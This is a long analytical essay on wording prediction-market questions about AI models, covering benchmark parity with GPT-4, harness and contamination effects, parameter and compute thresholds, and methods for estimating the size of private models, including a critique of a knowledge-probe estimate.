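No model passes under either rule, but Qwen 3.5 9B, from the Chinese company Alibaba, has an average only 0.4 points below GPT-4's. It beats GPT-4 by 20.8 points on HumanEval, which offsets most of its shortfall on MMLU, HellaSwag, ARC and WinoGrande. Without HumanEval, its average would be 3.9 points below GPT-4's. An average can depend heavily on one test where the reference model was weak, and GPT-4 in 2023 was weak at code. Counting wins avoids this, but then a lead of 0.1 points matters as much as a lead of 20. Ministral 3 8B, from the French company Mistral, gets one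 of its two wins by scoring 81.0 on DROP, against GPT-4's 80.9.

Epoch AI, a research organisation, publishes a more elaborate kind of average, which combines many benchmarks into a single index and gives each model a score with a 90% interval. A question writer could require the bottom of the candidate's interval to be above the reference model's score. For example, Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro scores 144.63 and OpenAI's o1 scores 142.67, but the bottom of Gemini's interval is 142.62, so Gemini would narrowly fail. This rule would make a model less likely to pass by luck, but it would also reject some models that really are better.

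### Leaderboard scores

Other question writers set a target score on a public leaderboard instead of comparing two models. Orrery's *Will the next GPT model released by OpenAI debut at a score* reproduces the terms of one such question on Polymarket, a real-money prediction market. It uses the Arena leaderboard, which rates models based on people's votes for the better of two models' answers.

The criteria leave very little to judgement. The resolver reads the Score column at noon Eastern time on the day after the model first appears, with style control off, so the site doesn't correct the scores for features such as length and formatting. If OpenAI adds several models on the same day, the highest score counts. If the page is down, the resolver uses the first score that becomes available, and if there is none after seven days, the market resolves NO.

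Polymarket ran several of these markets with different thresholds. On 10 July 2026, traders gave a 76% chance of a score of at least 1470, 51% for 1480, 16% for 1490 and 4% for 1500, so raising the threshold from 1480 to 1490 lowered the probability by 35 percentage points. These were small markets (the one for 1460 had about $14,000 in open orders), so the prices are imprecise, but the probability for a question about "GPT-4 level" performance could vary by a similar amount depending on how "level" is defined.

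A leaderboard would be a poor choice for the HRM question. Voters compare chat assistants, and Sapient Intelligence describes HRM-Text as a pre-alignment checkpoint that needs further training before anyone can use it for chat. HRM-Text would probably never appear on the leaderboard, so the question would resolve NO regardless of what the model could do.

### How scores change when the model doesn't

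The harness (the prompts, tools and scoring code used to run a test) can affect a benchmark score more than differences between models do. Schneider-Kamp and colleagues found that Google's Gemma 4 E4B scored 35.4 on MMLU when it had to answer with a single token and 68.6 when it could reason in text first.

Two teams can also publish very different scores for the same model. Ouro 1.4B, a model that loops through its layers, scored 87.0 on ARC in tests by Schneider-Kamp and colleagues and 60.9 in the HRM-Text paper. On GSM8K it scored lower in their tests (63.5) than in the paper (78.9), so no single adjustment would reconcile the two sets of results.

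Contamination, where test questions appear in the training data, raises a score without making the model more able. Wang and colleagues checked for this by searching their training data for sequences of tokens that also occur in the test questions. They counted a question as clean if less than 20% of its tokens were in such a match. They found a statistically significant effect on DROP when matching sequences of 13 tokens, with HRM-Text scoring 81.1 on the 5,904 clean questions and 85.5 on the 2,960 questions with the heaviest overlap. The effect was not significant with sequences of 20 tokens. HRM-Text's lead over GPT-4 shrinks from 1.3 points to 0.2 if only its score on the clean questions is used, although GPT-4's score on those questions is unknown and they may be harder than the rest. OpenAI also included part of GSM8K's training set in GPT-4's training data, which helped its score on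 that benchmark.

Training can also prepare a model for a test's format without including its questions. Schneider-Kamp and colleagues note that multiple-choice tasks dominate HRM-Text's training data, and four of its six overlapping tests are multiple-choice. When they asked models to summarise long government reports, HRM-Text scored lowest of all the models they tried, including several of about the same size. Its 4,096-token limit may partly explain this. GPT-4's tables contain no summarisation test, so such a weakness would not count against a candidate under Jasonb's rule.

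Faulty questions mostly hurt the candidate in this market, because GPT-4's scores on some tests are already close to the maximum. If the answer key for ARC were wrong on 4% of the questions, a model that answered every question correctly would score 96.0%, below GPT-4's 96.3%.

The last source of error is chance, since any test is only a sample of the questions its authors could have written. The standard error of a score *p* on *n* questions is at most

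$$\sqrt{\frac{p(1-p)}{n}}$$

DROP has 9,536 questions in Wang and colleagues' analysis, so the standard error of HRM-Text's 82.2% is about 0.4 points. If GPT-4 took a test of the same size, its standard error is about the same, and the standard error of the difference is about 0.56 points. HRM-Text's lead of 1.3 points is 2.3 times that, so luck with the questions is unlikely to explain it. But the outside score is 4.1 points lower, about ten times the standard error of a single score, so on a large test like DROP a resolver should worry far more about the harness than about sampling error.

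HumanEval is different because it has only 164 problems. Mimir v1.5 solved 120 of them (73.2%), and GPT-4 solved 110 (67.0%). The standard error of the difference is about five percentage points, so if the two models were equally able, Mimir would still lead by at least this much roughly one time in nine.

An even number of tests also makes an "at least half" rule easier to pass by chance. Suppose a candidate is exactly as good as GPT-4 on every test, so each result is a coin toss. With seven tests, it needs four wins and passes 50% of the time. With six, it needs three wins and passes 66% of the time. With two, it needs one win and passes 75% of the time. Real results aren't independent coin tosses, but a writer who uses "at least half" should still choose an odd number of tests.

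### A reference that stands still

GPT-4's 2023 scores are fixed, so everyone in Jasonb's market knew the scores a new model had to reach. But reaching them becomes easier each year for every kind of model. A commenter on *I am worried about near-term non-LLM AI developments* made this point in 2025, expecting much smaller ordinary language models to reach GPT-4's level by 2026.

The results from Schneider-Kamp and colleagues suggest that the commenter was nearly right even for tiny models. Ministral 3 8B, a transformer, beats GPT-4 by 8.6 points on HumanEval and narrowly on DROP, but falls 0.3 points short on GSM8K. Qwen 3.5 9B beats GPT-4 on all three, with about 0.5% of the parameters that GPT-4 has by the estimate Jasonb cites. GPT-4 stays ahead of both on MMLU, ARC, HellaSwag and WinoGrande. Both are among the smaller models on the market, and Jasonb's limit allows a model eleven times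 the size of Qwen 3.5 9B. An ordinary transformer with just under 100 billion parameters could very probably beat GPT-4 on four of the seven benchmarks by now.

This makes a YES easier to reach and less informative. A model of that size that matched GPT-4 in 2023 would have been evidence of a remarkable architecture, but in late 2026 it would mostly show that the developer had good data and had kept up with the field. The change was probably small over the six months that Jasonb's market was open, but if the same question had a deadline in 2030, the answer would depend mostly on whether anyone was still training HRMs.

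### A reference that moves

The alternative is to compare the candidate with the best models at the deadline. Manifold's market on whether transformers would still be the state of the art by 2026 works this way. It stood at 97% on 14 December 2025. Its creator set rules for unclear results. If the published evaluations aren't comparable but one architecture is obviously better overall, the creator decides. If the result is too close to call, the market resolves YES, because nothing has clearly surpassed transformers. This default favors the incumbent, which makes sense for a question about whether a paradigm has changed.

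Jasonb's own follow-up market on Manifold, which covers frontier architecture and runs to the end of 2026, also has a moving reference. The new architecture must be meaningfully different from an auto-regressive transformer, which writes each token from the tokens before it. The model must be significantly better than earlier language models in some important respect, such as how much it learns from the same data, and "generally on par" with auto-regressive transformers at most tasks.

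The market's price started at 46% in August 2025, with three traders, under the title *Significant advancement in frontier AI model architecture by 2027?*. The criteria then required a difference from "a transformer", which Jasonb had narrowed to "an auto-regressive transformer" by mid-September. The narrower phrase fits the rest of the criteria better. Under them, models that generate text by diffusion, refining a whole passage at once, can qualify, and many of those models are built from transformer layers. The price was 39% in Manifold's September copy and 27% on 19 April 2026.

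Around the start of May, an automated trader called Terminator2 estimated the chance of YES at 75%, when the market probability was about 28%. It argued that Mamba-3, the March 2026 version of the state space design, met all three criteria, which it listed as a non-transformer architecture, parity on standard benchmarks and use by independent laboratories. Another trader bought NO and told Terminator2 to check the criteria again.

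That trader was right about the list. Use by other laboratories isn't one of Jasonb's criteria, and Terminator2 had left out the requirement that the model be significantly better in some important respect. Mamba-3 might well meet that requirement, since it is meant to be more efficient, but Terminator2 didn't argue that it does.

The harder disagreement is about what "on par" means. If a new model has to match transformers of its own size, standard benchmarks could be enough. If it has to match the best transformers available, as the word "frontier" in the title suggests, someone first has to train a very large model with the new architecture. An earlier automated comment in Manifold's April copy made this distinction. It cited Nvidia's Nemotron-H, in which Mamba-2 blocks replace 92% of the attention layers and which reportedly matches transformers on several tests. It then raised the question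 of whether any such model would be competitive at full frontier scale, and put the chance of YES at 35%. Terminator2 conceded that its estimate would fall by at least 30 points if the criteria required more than competitive performance, so most of the gap between 75% and the market price comes from how one interprets "on par".

On the frontier reading, the score to match also rises quickly. Epoch AI finds that the top score on its index has risen by about 14 points a year since September 2024. At that rate, a model that matched the frontier when Jasonb opened the market in August 2025, and then stopped improving, would be about 19 points behind by the end of 2026. For comparison, OpenAI's o1-mini and o3, released seven months apart, differ by about ten points.

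Standard benchmarks may not settle which frontier model is better. In *The Evolution of Frontier Model Evaluation*, Nathan Lambert describes a week in February 2026 when Anthropic and OpenAI both released new models. Their headline scores barely differed, and he thinks people found out which model suited them only by using both. A resolver judging whether something is "generally on par" with such models will need to rely on similar impressions, which traders can't look up in advance.

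### Wording the parity condition

For a new HRM question with a fixed reference, the condition could read:

The model passes if it scores higher than GPT-4 on at least four of these seven tests: MMLU (GPT-4 scored 86.4), HellaSwag (95.3), ARC-Challenge (96.3), WinoGrande (87.5), HumanEval (67.0), DROP (80.9, by F1) and GSM8K (92.0). The model gets as many worked examples as GPT-4 had, gives one answer to each question and uses no tools. It may write out its reasoning only on GSM8K. Evaluators follow the developer's published instructions for running the model. The resolver uses the median of any independent scores published under these conditions, or the developer's score if there are none. A test with no score one month after the deadline counts as not beating GPT-4.

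The ban on written reasoning outside GSM8K copies the conditions OpenAI describes for GPT-4. It also suits a question about HRM, whose supporters claim it can reason internally. A question writer who cares only about what a model can do should drop the ban.

Counting a missing score as a loss prevents the developer from reducing the number of benchmarks counted by withholding scores, but a good model could fail because nobody tested it. This risk is low for a small open model, since YES holders can pay for the tests. ARC Prize's run of the original HRM on 100 puzzles took just over nine hours and cost $148.50. If a model is only available as a paid service, evaluators can still send it the questions.

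The wording has no minimum margin. Requiring a lead, such as two points, would demand more than parity, and a lucky answer could still change the result, just at a different score. The wording also has no clause on contamination, because a resolver can't check for it unless the developer publishes the training data.

Someone who mainly wants to know whether HRM outperforms other architectures at a similar size could keep the seven tests and replace GPT-4 as the reference model. The candidate would then have to beat the best model available at the deadline that uses another architecture and has at most, say, 20% more parameters. Mimir v1.5 beats GPT-4 on only two of the seven tests, but it beats the slightly larger Qwen 3.5 2B on all seven.

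## What a parameter-count threshold measures

Bigger language models usually do better, so without a size limit a developer could match GPT-4 by building an enormous HRM, which would mostly show that the developer could afford to build it. To match GPT-4 under Jasonb's limit, a model would need much more capability per parameter than GPT-4 has.

A size limit can also be a proxy for how much compute a model needs to run. A commenter on *I am worried about near-term non-LLM AI developments* thought existential risk could rise quite a bit if a non-LLM model were at least 100 times lighter than today's language models. A hundredth of GPT-4's supposed 1.76 trillion parameters is 17.6 billion. Jasonb's limit is more than five times that figure, so it is too loose to address the commenter's concern.

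A size limit was a better test of design while the leading models kept growing. In *Frontier language models have become much smaller*, Erdil traces the growth from 117 million parameters in GPT-1 to 175 billion in GPT-3 and about 1.8 trillion in GPT-4. The trend reversed in 2023, and when Erdil wrote, frontier models were about a tenth of GPT-4's size.

Better training can make a small model competitive without any new design. Nvidia built Nemotron 3.5 Super from the weights of Nemotron 3 Super and kept the same size (*Nemotron 3.5 Super and Lightning*, 2026). The new model scores 51.78% on SWE-bench Pro, a software engineering test, and beats Nemotron 3 Ultra, which uses about 4.6 times as many parameters per token. Since Nvidia started from an existing model, most of the gain probably comes from further training.

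### Total and active parameters

In a mixture-of-experts model, the total parameters are all the weights, and the active parameters are those the model uses for any one token. Nvidia's *Nemotron 3 Super* (2026) reports 120.6 billion total and 12.7 billion active parameters for the hybrid model of the same name. Each of the model's expert layers sends a token to 22 of its 512 experts and to one additional expert that processes every token.

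Mistral Large 4 is far bigger, with 1.05 trillion total and 52 billion active parameters (Mistral, 2026). news.at's *Mistral Large 4* explains that each token uses four of the model's 128 experts plus a shared expert. Both models exceed a limit of 100 billion total parameters but stay under a limit of 100 billion active ones. The same is true of Mistral's Small 4, which has 119 billion total parameters.

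The total parameter count determines how much memory the model needs and roughly limits how much information it can store. The active parameter count determines how much computation the model does per token, which is about two arithmetic operations for each active parameter. Large 4 therefore needs as much memory as a trillion-parameter model but does about as much computation per token as an ordinary 52-billion-parameter model.

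Jasonb's description on Manifold doesn't specify whether total or active parameters count. Total is the more natural reading, because the figure it cites for GPT-4 is usually understood as a total across experts. It also suits the purpose better. If only active parameters counted, an HRM the size of Large 4 would qualify with more than half as many stored weights as GPT-4 supposedly has, which would be weak evidence that the design uses each weight more efficiently.

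Questions that set a minimum total parameter count also have a weakness, because a model can meet the minimum while using only a small share of its parameters for each token. Under Manifold's *An AI model with 100 trillion parameters exists*, a trader asked about merging 1,400 copies of Meta's Llama 2 into a mixture of experts that uses two at a time, then training it briefly, and was told that this would count if it reached 100 trillion. (With the 70-billion-parameter version of Llama 2, it would reach only 98 trillion.) A similar Metaculus question, *Will a 100 trillion parameter deep learning model be trained before 2026?* (Barnett, 2020), resolved YES in March 2022, a year before OpenAI released GPT-4, which had perhaps a fiftieth of that number of parameters. Metaculus' *Will a dense machine learning model with at least 100 trillion parameters* (2023) keeps the threshold but requires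 a dense model, which uses all its weights for every token, so the total and active counts are the same.

Even a single type of count can vary between sources. Nemotron 3 Super has 12.7 billion active parameters with embeddings and 12.1 billion without. Mistral lists 6 billion active parameters for Small 4, while Nvidia's *Mistral Small 4 119B A6B* (2026) lists 6.5 billion. Gerke's *Large 4* reported about 49 billion active parameters for the October 2026 preview of Large 4, three billion fewer than in the released version. According to Lautier's *Mistral Large 4*, the preview then went through three weeks of reinforcement learning. That normally changes the values of the weights but not their number, so the method of counting may have changed instead. A question with a limit of 50 billion active parameters could have resolved either way, depending on the figure used.

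Mistral also lists a separate vision encoder of 1.6 billion parameters, which turns images into input for Large 4. A 99-billion-parameter language model with an encoder of that size would be under Jasonb's limit only if the resolver did not count the encoder's parameters.

### Running the same weights several times

HRM-Text is small on both counts, with about a billion parameters that are all active. But it runs them repeatedly, so its computation per token is closer to that of a larger model. With three fast steps and one slow step in each of Wang and colleagues' two cycles, the fast module runs six times and the slow module twice. Each has about half of the billion weights, so, ignoring embeddings, the number of times the model applies a weight per token is

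$$6 \times 0.5 + 2 \times 0.5 = 4 \text{ billion}$$

An ordinary transformer would need four billion parameters to do as much.

Training HRM-Text takes about three times the usual number of operations per weight. Training normally takes about six operations per weight per token, two to run the model forward and four to work backward and compute the corrections. HRM-Text runs eight module steps forward, but corrections go back through at most the last five. Each step uses half the weights, which makes 2 × 4 + 4 × 2.5 = 18 operations per weight per token. Multiplying 18 by a billion weights and 60 billion training tokens gives about 1.1 × 10²¹ operations, close to the 1.0 × 10²¹ that Wang and colleagues report.

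The table adds a hypothetical HRM just under Jasonb's limit, with the same schedule as HRM-Text. All figures are in billions.

| Model | Total parameters | Active parameters | Weight uses per token |
|---|---|---|---|
| HRM-Text | 1 | 1 | 4 |
| Nemotron 3 Super | 120.6 | 12.7 | 12.7 |
| Mistral Large 4 | 1,050 | 52 | 52 |
| Hypothetical large HRM | 99 | 99 | 396 |

The hypothetical HRM would meet the size condition even though it would do more than seven times as much computation per token as Mistral Large 4, which fails it. That is acceptable if the question is about how much a model can do with a limited number of stored weights, but not if it is about models that need little computation.

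The numbers of fast and slow cycles are also adjustable settings in the code on Sapient Intelligence's model card, and increasing them adds computation without adding parameters. The company advertises this on the card as "effectively unbounded compute depth at bounded parameter count". More cycles won't necessarily improve the answers, but a parameter limit doesn't restrict how many the model can run.

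Two models with the same schedule and size can also differ in how much compute they use, though a size limit treats them as equal. TRM, the HRM variant with one shared set of weights, uses all its weights at each step, while HRM uses half. Wang and colleagues trained a TRM and an HRM with 0.6 billion parameters each, and the TRM took about twice as much compute (1.1 × 10²¹ operations against 0.5 × 10²¹). It scored 4.6 points higher on HellaSwag and almost the same on GSM8K.

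Computation per token also leaves out how many tokens a model writes. Lautier reports that Large 4 uses 47% fewer tokens per task on average than GLM-5.3, which has nearly the same score on a coding index. A model that writes long chains of thought can therefore need a lot of computation per task even if it needs little per token.

### Variants, versions and systems

Distillation trains a small model to imitate a larger one. This complicates a size limit because much of the small model's ability may come from the larger model, whose parameters aren't counted.

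Manifold's *Will GPT-5 have over 1 trillion parameters?* concerns the model OpenAI first released as GPT-5. Smaller distilled variants and larger variants trained later don't affect the result. If OpenAI announces several variants together, any of them can make the market resolve YES, even if their releases are staggered. The market was still open on 9 May 2026 because resolution requires a figure from an official source. It stood at 93% that day, with 54 traders.

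A trader asked the creator how to count the parameters in a mixture of experts. The creator replied that whoever reported the number would decide, but expected the count to include every value that is adjusted in training and kept for using the model, "before distillation". That would include embeddings but not the optimizer's temporary values.

Those rules make sense for a minimum size, where the writer doesn't want a large model to be overlooked because a smaller one was derived from it. With a maximum size, the writer is interested in the smaller model. If a laboratory trained a trillion-parameter HRM and distilled it into a 60-billion-parameter one that matched GPT-4, Jasonb's wording would presumably allow a YES. People could run the smaller model cheaply, which matters if the concern is how widely such models could spread. But its success wouldn't show that an HRM of that size could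 have learned as much without the larger model.

Banning distilled models would be hard. Wang and colleagues trained HRM-Text from random weights, but partly on synthetic answers and on data from which they had removed long chains of thought, mostly generated by reasoning models. A strict ban on learning from larger models could therefore exclude it.

Manifold's *Will Transformer-Based LLMs Make Up ≥75% of Parameters* classifies models by the architecture of the finished system, so a Mamba model distilled from a transformer doesn't count as a transformer. If a system contains several language models, the market's creator adds up all their weights. The creator calls this total "activation parameters", which sounds like the number of active parameters.

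Jasonb's criteria don't cover systems of several models. Suppose a product sends some requests to an HRM with 60 billion parameters and others to one with 50 billion. Each is under the limit, but their combined 110 billion parameters exceed it. If both models contribute to the benchmark scores, adding their parameter counts is the better rule, because otherwise a developer could divide a large model into specialists and submit the set as one small model.

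A model can improve between versions while its name and parameter count stay the same. Lautier reports that Mistral Large 4 rose from 28% in the preview to 41% at release on Terminal-Bench 4.0, which tests work in a command-line terminal. The parameter count can also change between versions. Large 3 had 675 billion total parameters, according to Nvidia's *Mistral Large 3 675B Instruct 2512*, while Large 4 has 1.05 trillion. A resolver could combine benchmark scores from one version with a parameter count from another.

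Quantization is easier to handle because it stores each weight in fewer bits without changing the number of weights. Nvidia released Nemotron 3 Super in 16-bit, 8-bit and 4-bit formats, all with the same number of parameters. The 75% market counts the original weights regardless of their precision.

A resolver who estimates a parameter count from file size can still get it wrong. Lautier gives 610 gigabytes for the 4-bit version of Large 4. Dividing by half a byte per weight gives 1.22 trillion parameters, which is 16% too many, probably because developers keep some weights at higher precision and store extra scaling factors. The "1-bit" version takes 233 gigabytes, which at one bit per weight would give 1.86 trillion. A question about who can run a model at home should set its limit in gigabytes, but the capability test would also need to use the compressed version, since compression can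 make the model worse.

### Limits on training compute

A question writer could instead set a threshold on training computation. Manifold's *Will a lab train a >=1e26 FLOP state space model* required at least 10²⁶ operations by the end of 2025. Its creator argued that such a training run would cost many millions of dollars, so it would be a sign that leading laboratories were making large bets on the design. On 13 September 2025, the market's probability was 25%, with 32 traders.

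Compute is a better measure of such a bet than size. Merging 1,400 copies of Llama 2 would produce a model with an enormous number of parameters but very little new training, so it couldn't meet a threshold for compute used to train the new model. Nemotron 3 Super has 120 billion parameters, of which 12.7 billion are active. At six operations per active parameter per token, training it on 25 trillion tokens took about 1.9 × 10²⁴ operations. Even if it had come out in time and the question's creator had accepted hybrids, it would have needed about 50 times more compute to qualify.

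Training compute also distinguishes between small models that a parameter limit treats alike. Wang and colleagues estimate that Qwen 3.5 2B took 432 times as much training compute as HRM-Text, though both are tiny by Jasonb's standard. If the claim to test is that HRM reduces the compute needed for training, a limit on training compute tests it more directly. But training compute is a poor guide to how much compute a model needs to run, because a developer can use a great deal of it to train a small model.

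The evidence is no easier to get. Even with a published file of weights, outsiders can't tell how many tokens the developer used in training. HRM-Text's developers disclose enough for a rough check of their total of 10²¹ operations. They report using 16 H100 chips for 46 hours, or about 2.6 million chip-seconds. That implies around 380 trillion operations per chip per second, a plausible rate at roughly 40% of the chip's theoretical maximum. The check still relies on their account of the run. For Large 4, Gerke reports 3,800 chips, but calculating the total also requires knowing how long the run lasted and how heavily Mistral used the chips.

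The question writer also has to decide which training compute counts. Nemotron 3.5 Super started from weights that had already taken about 1.9 × 10²⁴ operations to train, and a resolver could include those operations or count only the new training. Similarly, a resolver could include or exclude the compute used to train a distilled model's teacher. The state space market requires only "credible evidence" and doesn't specify which compute to count.

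The Manifold question *How much compute will be used to train GPT-5?* used ranges instead of one threshold. After a trader pointed out that the ranges were uneven, the creator, Tamay Besiroglu, changed them to steps of roughly a factor of three. The trader agreed that the new ranges were much more even, but sold their positions because the options no longer matched what they had bought. Wide ranges suit a quantity that outsiders know only roughly, but the question writer has to settle them before trading starts.

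### Wording the size condition

For a new HRM question, total parameters are still the best basis, because anyone can check them when the weights are public. The condition could read:

> The model must have fewer than 100 billion total parameters. This total includes every trained weight that the system could use on the benchmark tests, including all experts and embeddings. If the system uses several models, the total includes the weights of all of them. Each weight counts once, regardless of its precision or how often the system runs it. The total excludes databases and teacher models used only in training. The parameter count and all the benchmark scores must belong to the same version, released by the deadline. Distilled versions may qualify.

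Under this wording, HRM-Text and Nemotron 3.5 Lightning, which has 30 billion total parameters, meet the size condition. Nemotron 3 Super and both Mistral 4 models fail it. A vision encoder's parameters don't count if the tests contain only text.

The hypothetical HRM with 99 billion parameters still passes. A question writer who also wants to limit the compute used per token could require the model to apply fewer than 100 billion weights per token, counting a weight each time it is used. With HRM-Text's schedule, a model could then have at most about 25 billion parameters, and a model with more cycles would have to be smaller.

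## Estimating the size of a model whose weights are private

A forecaster applying a size limit to a private model has to estimate its size from the developer's statements, leaks, the model's speed and running cost, or its factual knowledge. The errors in these estimates are easiest to express as factors. An estimate of 60 billion parameters that could be off by a factor of 3 in either direction covers 20 billion to 180 billion, a range that includes Jasonb's limit.

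### Statements from developers and executives

The developer's own figure is the best evidence, because the developer can count the parameters directly. Differences in definition usually change the figure only slightly. The conflicting counts of active parameters for Nemotron 3 Super, Mistral Small 4 and Mistral Large 4 all differ by less than 10%. A dishonest figure could be off by any amount, and outsiders would need another method to detect the error.

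Executives at other companies are much less reliable. In 2021 Andrew Feldman, who runs the chip company Cerebras, told Wired that GPT-4 would have about 100 trillion parameters, citing conversations with OpenAI. GPT-4 did not exist yet, so at best he was describing a plan. If the usual figure of 1.76 trillion is right, his number was about 57 times the actual size.

### Where GPT-4's 1.76 trillion comes from

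OpenAI's technical report on GPT-4 gives no parameter count, citing competition and safety. In June 2023 the programmer George Hotz said on the Latent Space podcast that GPT-4 was a mixture of eight models with 220 billion parameters each, which would total 1.76 trillion. Soumith Chintala, a researcher at Meta, then wrote that he might have heard the same.

A month later, the newsletter SemiAnalysis described the model as having 16 experts of about 111 billion parameters each, plus about 55 billion parameters that every token uses. That makes 1.83 trillion, 4% more than Hotz's total, although the two accounts give different numbers of experts. In March 2024, Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, said in a keynote that OpenAI's most advanced model had about 1.8 trillion parameters.

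These accounts may all go back to the same few people, so they may not be independent. Huang may have known the number because his company supplied the chips, or he may have repeated one that was already public.

Hotz's multiplication also assumes that the eight models share no parameters. In most mixture-of-experts models, the experts share attention layers, which is why Mistral's Mixtral 8x7B has about 47 billion parameters instead of 56 billion. At the same ratio, GPT-4 would have about 1.5 trillion.

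None of this affects the HRM market, because its limit doesn't depend on GPT-4's true size.

### Speed and price

To produce a token, a chip has to read from memory every weight the token uses. The speed of a service therefore limits how many weights that can be:

$$\text{weights read per token} \le \frac{\text{memory bandwidth}}{\text{tokens per second} \times \text{bytes per weight}}$$

Suppose a service generates 100 tokens per second for each user and runs on eight of Nvidia's H100 chips. Each chip can read about 3.35 terabytes per second, so together they can read at most 268 gigabytes in the hundredth of a second that one token takes. If each weight takes one byte, the model uses at most 268 billion weights per token.

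Outsiders usually have to guess most of these inputs. Chips rarely reach their full bandwidth, and at half of it the estimate falls to 134 billion active parameters. If the developer stores each weight in half a byte, the estimate returns to 268 billion. Many services also use a small model to draft several tokens, which the large model checks in one pass. If each pass yields three tokens on average, the large model could have about 800 billion active parameters and still run at the same speed.

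A model's price gives a looser limit on its size. Suppose a developer charges $10 per million tokens and rents chips at $2 an hour. The price of one token then covers 0.018 seconds of chip time. At 380 trillion operations per second, the rate implied by HRM-Text's training run, a chip can do 6.8 trillion operations in that time, enough for 3.4 trillion active parameters. But chips usually do far less useful arithmetic per second when generating text than when training. If they run at a tenth of that rate and the developer makes a 50% profit margin, the limit falls to 170 billion active parameters.

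Analysts estimate a private model's size by comparing it with open models of known size on similar hardware. In an article for Epoch AI, Erdil used speeds and prices to estimate that OpenAI's GPT-4o has around 200 billion parameters and Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet has around 400 billion, but warned that these figures could easily be off by a factor of two.

The method also depends on the architecture. It underestimates the size of a mixture of experts because speed reflects only the active parameters, which in Mistral Large 4 are a twentieth of the total. It overestimates the size of an HRM because the model uses its weights more than once per token. HRM-Text applies them four times, so a private HRM with the same schedule and 60 billion parameters would run about as slowly as an ordinary transformer with 240 billion. An analyst who didn't know the design would conclude that it was well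 over Jasonb's limit.

Researchers have also inferred internal details of models from the outputs of paid services. *Black-Box Inference of LLM Architectural Properties with Restrictive API Access* (Ellis, 2026) concludes that current services don't restrict access enough to hide these details fully.

### Knowledge probes

Another approach is to ask a model obscure questions and infer its size from how many it can answer. Bojie Li, chief scientist of the AI assistant company Pine AI, published a method of this kind in *Incompressible Knowledge Probes* in April 2026 and has since revised it. Li argues that developers keep finding ways to fit more reasoning skill into the same number of weights, but a model still has to store arbitrary facts, such as the year a small town was founded, because it can't work them out. If any year from 1500 to 2025 is plausible, the answer takes about nine bits.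 Experiments suggest that transformers store two to four bits of factual knowledge per parameter, so each such fact takes up roughly two to five parameters.

In principle, counting everything a model knows would give a minimum for its size. That is impractical, so Li uses a sample of 1,400 questions in seven tiers of 200.

| Tier | Size at which models start to answer (billions) | Example |
|---|---|---|
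| 1 | 0.1–0.5 | Capital of Norway |
| 2 | 0.5–7 | Composer of the *Enigma Variations* |
| 3 | 7–32 | Founding year of Hunan Normal University |
| 4 | 32–235 | Founding year of Lawrence Heritage State Park |
| 5 | 235–1,000 | Founding year of the town of Eliot, Maine |
| 6 | 1,000–10,000 | Research field of the computer scientist Jeffrey Helt |
| 7 | Over 10,000 | Country in which Tadekho Hill lies |

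Six landmark models of increasing ability determine the tiers. A question belongs to tier 4, for example, if the fourth landmark answers it correctly and the third doesn't. Tier 7 holds the questions that none of the six answers correctly. The sixth landmark is Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro, whose size is secret, so the range for tier 6 is an assumption.

GPT-5 wrote most of the easy questions. It could not write reliable questions beyond its own knowledge, so the hard ones come from Wikidata, a public database of facts, and from records of computer science researchers.

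In the April version, a correct answer scored 1, a refusal 0 and a wrong answer −1. For questions about researchers, an answer that named the right field but gave no supporting detail scored half a point. The model's overall score, *A*, is the average of its seven tier averages.

### From a score to a size

Li then fitted a straight line to the scores of 89 open models, from 135 million to 1.6 trillion parameters. With *N* in billions, the line was

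$$A = 0.147 \log_{10} N + 0.132$$

A straight line is plausible because the number of times the web mentions a fact falls off steeply from famous facts to obscure ones. Each tier's score rises along an S-shaped curve as models grow, and the average of seven such curves, each starting at a larger size, is close to a line. To estimate the size of a private model, one turns the equation round:

$$N = 10^{(A - 0.132)/0.147}$$

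OpenAI's GPT-5.5 scored 0.719, which gives about 9.8 trillion parameters with these rounded coefficients. The paper's figure was 9.7 trillion.

The estimate is very sensitive to the score. If *A* rises by 0.05, *N* grows by a factor of $10^{0.05/0.147}$, or about 2.2. On 1,400 questions, a rise of 0.05 is 70 points, which a model could gain by correctly answering 70 questions it had refused or 35 it had got wrong.

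Li's line has an R² of 0.917, so size accounts for 92% of the variation in scores among the 89 models. But the largest model is about 12,000 times the size of the smallest, and even a crude measure would separate them. The prediction interval is more informative about a single model. Scores typically miss the line by 0.042, which, divided by the slope, is 0.29 on the base-10 logarithmic scale of size. A 90% interval extends about 1.66 times that far each way, or a factor of 3.0 above and below the estimate. For GPT-5.5, the stated interval was 3.2 to 28.7 trillion parameters.

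Li checked the line by leaving out one model at a time and predicting its size from the others. The median error was a factor of 1.59, and 87.6% of the predictions were within a factor of 3. Two of the worst misses put models on the wrong side of Jasonb's limit of 100 billion parameters. Nvidia's Nemotron-70B came out at about 490 billion, and Meta's Llama 4 Scout, which has 109 billion, came out at about 18 billion.

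The 89 models also exclude the worst cases, because Li tested 96 open models and dropped those that refused far too many questions or that later training had damaged. A fit to all 96, which the paper uses for another purpose, has an R² of 0.761. Nobody knows beforehand whether Li would have dropped a given private model.

These estimates can be checked for only a few private models. For GPT-4, the April version gave 666 billion parameters, with an interval from 223 billion to 2.0 trillion. The leaked figure is within that interval but is 2.6 times the estimate. For GPT-4o, the April version gave 720 billion parameters, which is 3.6 times Erdil's estimate based on speed and price.

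### The replication

An estimate that GPT-5.5 has 9.7 trillion parameters spread on Twitter. Two LessWrong users, Benjamin and Lawrence, reran Li's code to check it and found two important problems.

The first was an undocumented floor. Small models tend to guess, so a penalty for wrong answers pushes their scores on the hard tiers below zero. According to Li's paper, the scores kept these negative values, but the code replaced them with zero. Models under a billion parameters averaged about 0.05 with the floor and −0.39 without it, while models over 500 billion averaged 0.57 and 0.51. The floor therefore shrank the gap between small and large models from 0.90 to 0.52 and flattened the line, so the same difference in score implied a larger difference in size. An extra 0.05 in score multiplies the size estimate by 2.2 with the floor and by 1.5 without it.

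The second problem was ambiguous or wrong questions, of which Benjamin and Lawrence flagged 131 out of 1,400 (9.4%). The worst group was questions about researchers, a quarter of which named someone who shares a name with another well-cited researcher. One of the Wikidata questions asked which country Cape Simpson is in and expected Greenland, but there are also Cape Simpsons in Alaska and the Antarctic. A model that answers for one of those loses a point it would have kept by refusing to answer.

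With both corrections, the estimated parameter count fell from 9.7 trillion to about 1.5 trillion for GPT-5.5 and from 4.0 trillion to 1.1 trillion for Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.7. R² dropped to 0.815, and the interval widened from a factor of 3.0 to 5.7, so GPT-5.5 could have between about 0.26 and 8.3 trillion parameters. The replicators warned against taking 1.5 trillion as the true size either. They saw the drop as evidence that the method depends too much on choices that nobody had justified.

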